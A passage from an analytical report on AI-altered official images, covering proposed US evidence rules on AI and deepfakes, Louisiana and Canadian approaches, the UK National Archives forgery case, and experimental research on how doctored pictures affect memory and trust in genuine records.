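Opinion on Rule 707 was more divided. Of 59 written comments, three supported the rule as published, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, Idaho's chief federal defender, gave the example of software that copies a phone's contents and also infers relationships from them.

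Business groups objected for a different reason. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The redraft partly meets this objection because it normally requires an expert to satisfy the judge, but the expert still need not testify to the jury.

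### The Boston meeting

On October 15, 2026, the committee met in Boston and heard from a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not expect scientists to find a way to detect them. She added that each company uses its own watermarking system, so no single method can check every file. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people can't distinguish the newest models' output from authentic media.

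IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) compares these warnings with the responses of the fifteen judges in the survey. Brinsa points out that both speakers work on the labels and watermarks that would become more valuable if detection failed. He still considers them honest, though he treats Anderson's claim as a prediction. If the speakers are right, judges will have to rely on records of how a file was made and kept. For official images, the government holds most of those records.

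The warnings did not speed up the rulemaking. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that the project was stalled by worries about the burden on litigators, the pace of technology and the definition of AI, and that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it.

Putting Rule 707 aside is easier to defend than abandoning Rule 901(c). Judges can often require an expert for AI output under existing rules, and AI is hard to define. But if a witness vouches for an official photograph, a judge has no clear authority under Rule 901(a) to exclude it just because the judge thinks it is probably false. The committee could address that narrow problem without defining AI if it applied the two burdens to any credible claim that someone falsified what an image shows.

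### Louisiana, other states and Canada

A 2025 amendment to Louisiana's Code of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer who should have known that an item was false or artificially manipulated, and did not disclose it, violates the law. The advantage over Rule 901(c) is that the lawyer must check even if the opponent suspects nothing. A government lawyer with a picture from an agency's website would have good reason to ask for the camera file. But the duty doesn't bind people who represent themselves, and it is a poor fit for prosecutors because it is part of the Code of Civil Procedure.

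Other states have moved toward guidance or are still drafting. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed its Rules 707 and 901 as in draft that January. Thomson Reuters describes two short reference cards for judges that its research institute published with the National Center for State Courts. The cards separate AI evidence that a party acknowledges as such, like an accident reconstruction, from AI evidence that a party presents as authentic. A government photograph can move from the second group to the first if an agency discloses an AI edit only after someone asks.

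The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, also chose guidance. On October 20, 2026, it released advice on digital media evidence alongside new guidelines on judges' own use of AI. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the advice has checklists for acknowledged, unacknowledged and "indirect" AI evidence. The defense lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the advice creates no new law and that judges are to apply existing principles such as authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination.

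The Canadian advice treats fabricated evidence and false claims of fabrication as separate risks. It advises judges to decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them merely because the technology exists nor dismissing them out of hand. Its example is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A US judge following draft Rule 901(c) would reach the same result.

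The two approaches would differ more over a picture like the weeping image. Canadian law, like Rule 901(a), sets a low threshold for authenticating electronic documents, and the guidance can't raise it. A Canadian judge who doubted an official photograph would have to give it little weight or exclude it as unfairly prejudicial. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that litigators there expect more fabrications and more false accusations. Guidance is quicker to change, since the council can revise its checklists whenever the technology changes, while a US committee that started work in 2023 has yet to publish a deepfake rule for comment.

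## What could altered official images do to the historical record?

The worst damage would come from losing the originals, because historians can usually expose a false picture if they have a genuine one to compare it with. Doctored pictures can also distort what people remember, and politicians can gain by calling true reports fake, but experiments suggest both effects have limits. Governments retouched photographs long before AI, but AI lets any press office make realistic alterations cheaply and in large numbers, and few viewers can spot them by eye.

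### When only the altered copy survives

Copies of the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong in tears will survive on phones, news sites and servers whatever the government does with its own. The camera file may exist in only one place, so an office could lose it or leave it out of a transfer to NARA without anyone outside noticing.

Wide circulation may also make the false version more convincing. In the Tel Aviv University study *Seeing Is Believing?*, researchers showed people real photographs and AI-generated images, then later showed them some of the same images mixed with new ones. Images seemed more real to people who had seen them before.

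A historian who can't get the camera file would look for copies outside the government. News agencies keep their own pictures, but only of events their photographers attended. Bystanders often film arrests, as Levy Armstrong's husband did, but few plan to preserve the video for decades.

Web archives save what officials published. The best known, the nonprofit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, can capture a single social media post. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) linked to a capture of the X post that carried the video. The capture's web address includes the time it was made, to the second. Anyone can save a government post in the same way before an official deletes it.

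A web capture is good evidence of what a public page showed at a particular time. But it holds only the copy the platform served, which is usually compressed, so it can't replace a camera file. The Wayback Machine may also save a page's text and pictures at different times, so a historian should check the image's own capture date.

The End of Term Web Archive, a joint project of the Internet Archive, the Library of Congress and other institutions, collects federal websites around each presidential transition, so it could easily miss a picture that an agency posted in January 2026 and removed a year later.

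Web archiving has also become harder. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that block the crawler commonly used for the Wayback Machine. Reddit blocks it too, and *The Guardian* filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's interface. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told The Next Web that the archive is "collateral damage" and already limits bulk downloads (*News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*).

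These blocks matter for altered images because people often learn from news coverage that a picture is false. *The New York Times*, which tested both arrest photographs with a detector, is among the publishers restricting the Wayback Machine. Publishers keep their own archives, but readers can use them only while the publisher maintains them and allows access. EFF reports that Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles saved at the Internet Archive.

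### Forged papers in the UK National Archives

Someone can also add a false record to a genuine collection. According to The Irish Times' *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, investigators found that someone had planted 29 forged papers in 12 files at the UK National Archives between 2000 and 2005. Three books by the historian Martin Allen relied on them. Their most sensational claim was that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Winston Churchill's orders. The accepted view is that Himmler killed himself.

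Outsiders alerted The National Archives to the forgeries. A historian of the Second World War wrote to it in October 2004 to question some of the papers, but its *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* says that a limited examination led to no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a journalist at the *Daily Telegraph*, raised doubts again. The newspaper paid for a laboratory to test five papers under the archive's supervision, and all five were forgeries. Government laboratories then identified most of the other forgeries.

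Some of the evidence of forgery was physical. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that letterheads on papers dated 1945 came from a laser printer, a device that did not exist until the 1970s. According to Fenton's *Martin Allen*, the forger typed all 29 papers on only four typewriters. The Irish Times' *Integrity of archives* reports that investigators also found forged signatures and incorrect names and titles. The archive classed six papers as likely forgeries without laboratory tests because their formatting, dating and style resembled those of the proven fakes.

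Allen was believed to be the only reader who had requested every affected file. He told the *Telegraph*, "I think I have been set up" (carried by Taipei Times, *Himmler assassination documents faked*, 2005). Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to bring a case.

The table considers whether the same kinds of evidence would expose an official image that was synthetic from the start.

| What exposed the papers | Digital equivalent | Would it work? |
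|---|---|---|
| Laser printing on papers dated 1945 | An AI company's watermark in a supposed photograph | Only if the tool added one and it survived |
| The same four typewriters | Technical traces shared by several images | Sometimes, if the forger made many images in the same way |
| Wrong names and titles | Errors in captions, uniforms or settings | Yes, if an expert looks |
| One reader who had requested every file | A log of who added each file | Yes, if someone planted the image after transfer |
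| A historian's doubts about the story | The same | Less likely for a picture of a routine event |

Watermarks expose some fakes. Lead Stories identified the bear video as fake because OpenAI's checker found a watermark in it. People do much worse without such tools. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) summarizes recent studies in which participants did only slightly better than guessing.

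A reader would find it harder to plant a digital file in an archive than a sheet of paper, because archives give readers copies and an added file wouldn't appear on the list of hashes made at transfer. The record is more vulnerable before transfer. If a press office generated a picture of a calm detention center and transferred it with its other photographs, the custody records would be in perfect order even though the picture was false. The best check is to ask for the camera file, since a genuine photograph should once have had one. But if the office routinely deletes camera files, a missing one isn't evidence that the picture is fake.

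The archive moved the forgeries to a separate series, where readers can still consult them, and the Daily Herald reported that the archive had put copies online with some of the forensic findings. This is a good precedent for altered images, because a historian who comes across Allen's claims can see why the papers behind them are false.

### What doctored pictures do to memory

Historians also rely on people's recollections, which pictures can change. In 2007 the psychologists Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus tested this by showing 299 people aged 19 to 84 either real or altered photographs of two protests, according to Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories*. One altered picture added a crowd beside the man facing the tanks in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The other added riot police and a masked protester to a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome.

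*Changing History* (Agnoli, 2007) reports that people who saw an altered picture of the Tiananmen protest estimated a larger crowd. People who saw an altered picture of a protest in Rome remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests.

Later work found weaker effects. Nash's *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* describes three experiments with 594 people in Britain. For the first, a graphic artist altered a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay by adding protest placards and riot police and making the runner look worried instead of jubilant. The other two used photographs of the 2011 royal wedding. Answers differed significantly between groups on 8 of 28 questions, while the 2007 study found effects in 16 of 27 tests. But in all three experiments, people who saw a doctored picture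 thought protesters made up a larger share of the crowd.

Nash also tested pictures that were obviously fake. Some participants saw the note "This image has been Photoshopped," and others saw a deliberately clumsy edit in which a police motorcycle was missing its front wheel. These pictures influenced beliefs about as much as the convincing ones. This is a problem for any archive or law that relies on labels, because readers can know a picture is false and still come away with a distorted impression of the event.

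The main experiment with AI edits is in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 200 Americans 24 images, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set labeled "AI-enhanced image." For two of the four groups, the researchers had used AI to change 12 of the images, including one in which they changed a woman's expression. The participants then answered questions about the *original* images.

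| Second set | Average false memories, out of 12 | Compared with unedited images |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited images | 2.3 | 1 |
| AI videos made from unedited images | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos made from AI-edited images | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

People in the last group were also more confident in their false memories than those who saw unedited images. The experiment is a reasonable model of a witness who attends an arrest and later sees an altered picture of it. It fits the general public less well, because most people who saw the picture of Levy Armstrong in tears had no memory of the arrest to distort. The experiment tested memories within minutes, so it doesn't show whether the errors last. No one appears to have published a replication.

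It is also unclear whether pictures do more harm than words. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found no consistent evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. Many of those studies, like the 2007 experiment, had no text version for comparison. Earlier work that did compare the two found that doctored photographs created no more false memories than written accounts. However, *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) found that people were more likely to believe false headlines if a realistic picture seemed to prove them. Archivists should therefore preserve and check the caption of an official picture as carefully as the picture.

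### Dismissing real pictures as fake

People may also reject genuine records as fake. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. The White House told news outlets that it showed a contractor at work. Hours later, Newsday reports, Trump said the video had "got to be fake" and blamed AI. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Historians will find two incompatible official accounts of the video.

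The best evidence on whether such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). In five experiments, 15,287 American adults learned about real politicians' embarrassing remarks, and some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake.

Among people who had read the story, the false denial raised support for the politician by about 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In one of them, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Among people who had watched a video of the remarks, the denial raised support in only one of four comparisons, when the politician also tried to rally supporters against opponents. The false denials generally didn't reduce trust in the media, and Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's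 gain.

These results are reassuring about video, but the researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video became easy to make. They also didn't test still photographs, which people have long known are easy to fake.

More recent experiments suggest that awareness of AI does weaken trust in real footage. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), some of the 100 participants watched clearly labeled AI videos and the rest watched real ones. Everyone then watched real videos, and those who had seen the AI videos doubted the real footage more. Official fakes could similarly weaken trust in official photographs, such as ICE's Portland picture, which DHS defended with surveillance video.

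One could argue that people are simply becoming more careful, and *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) gives this view some support. Participants watched a real or deepfake video of a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from -3 to +3. Some first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist.

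| Video | Guilt rating without warning | Guilt rating after general warning |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 |

The warning reduced reliance on the fake video by twice as much as on the real one, but the real video still lost about a third of its effect. The warning made no significant difference to whether people thought either video was a deepfake. Each group had only about 40 people. Warning people that the video was a deepfake didn't remove its influence either, though the researchers note that the fictional setup may have encouraged people to play along.

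Public suspicion alone doesn't give careful viewers a way to check a picture. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), about trials at the International Criminal Court, points out that a claim of fakery can be useful to a defendant even if it never persuades the judges. Similarly, a future government could claim that an embarrassing archived photograph was fake long after the photographer had died. A camera file with a hash from the day of the event would be the best evidence against that claim.

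### Retouching before AI

People altered official images long before AI. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* notes that image manipulation is almost as old as photography. Soviet retouchers removed Nikolai Yezhov, a disgraced secret police chief, from a photograph of him walking beside Stalin. In 2011 a Chinese government website posted a picture of three officials who seemed to float above a road, which Nash describes as a blatant fake.

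Historians coped with such pictures because they rarely rely on a single source and compare photographs with other prints, letters, diaries and court records. Yezhov's removal is famous because the earlier picture survived. Comparison also exposed the altered arrest photograph within a day, and the UK forgeries failed partly because they conflicted with other evidence. An official who alters one picture of a well-documented event is unlikely to mislead historians for long.

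This is a strong argument about famous events. It is weaker for ordinary ones, because AI changes three things.

Altering a photograph now takes less skill and time. Nash needed a professional artist to add protesters and change a runner's expression. Reporters who wanted to reproduce Levy Armstrong's tears only had to ask a chatbot. When retouching took skilled staff time, governments mostly altered images that mattered politically. A press officer can now alter a routine photograph on a whim.

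Historians could investigate an occasional retouched photograph individually, but not thousands of altered pictures among millions of genuine ones. Some changes may not be deliberate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that phones can combine the best parts of several shots or remove unwanted details when someone takes a picture. If an agent photographs an arrest with such a phone, even the earliest surviving file may show a moment that never happened.

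*Visible traces.* Anyone could see that the Chinese officials were floating. The weeping image had no such obvious flaw.

Historians will therefore depend more on comparing official images with independent records, which is possible only if such records survive. A mass protest leaves thousands of videos, but when agents detain someone inside a government building, the agency's own photograph may be the only one. If its staff altered that photograph and discarded the camera file, historians would have nothing to compare it with.
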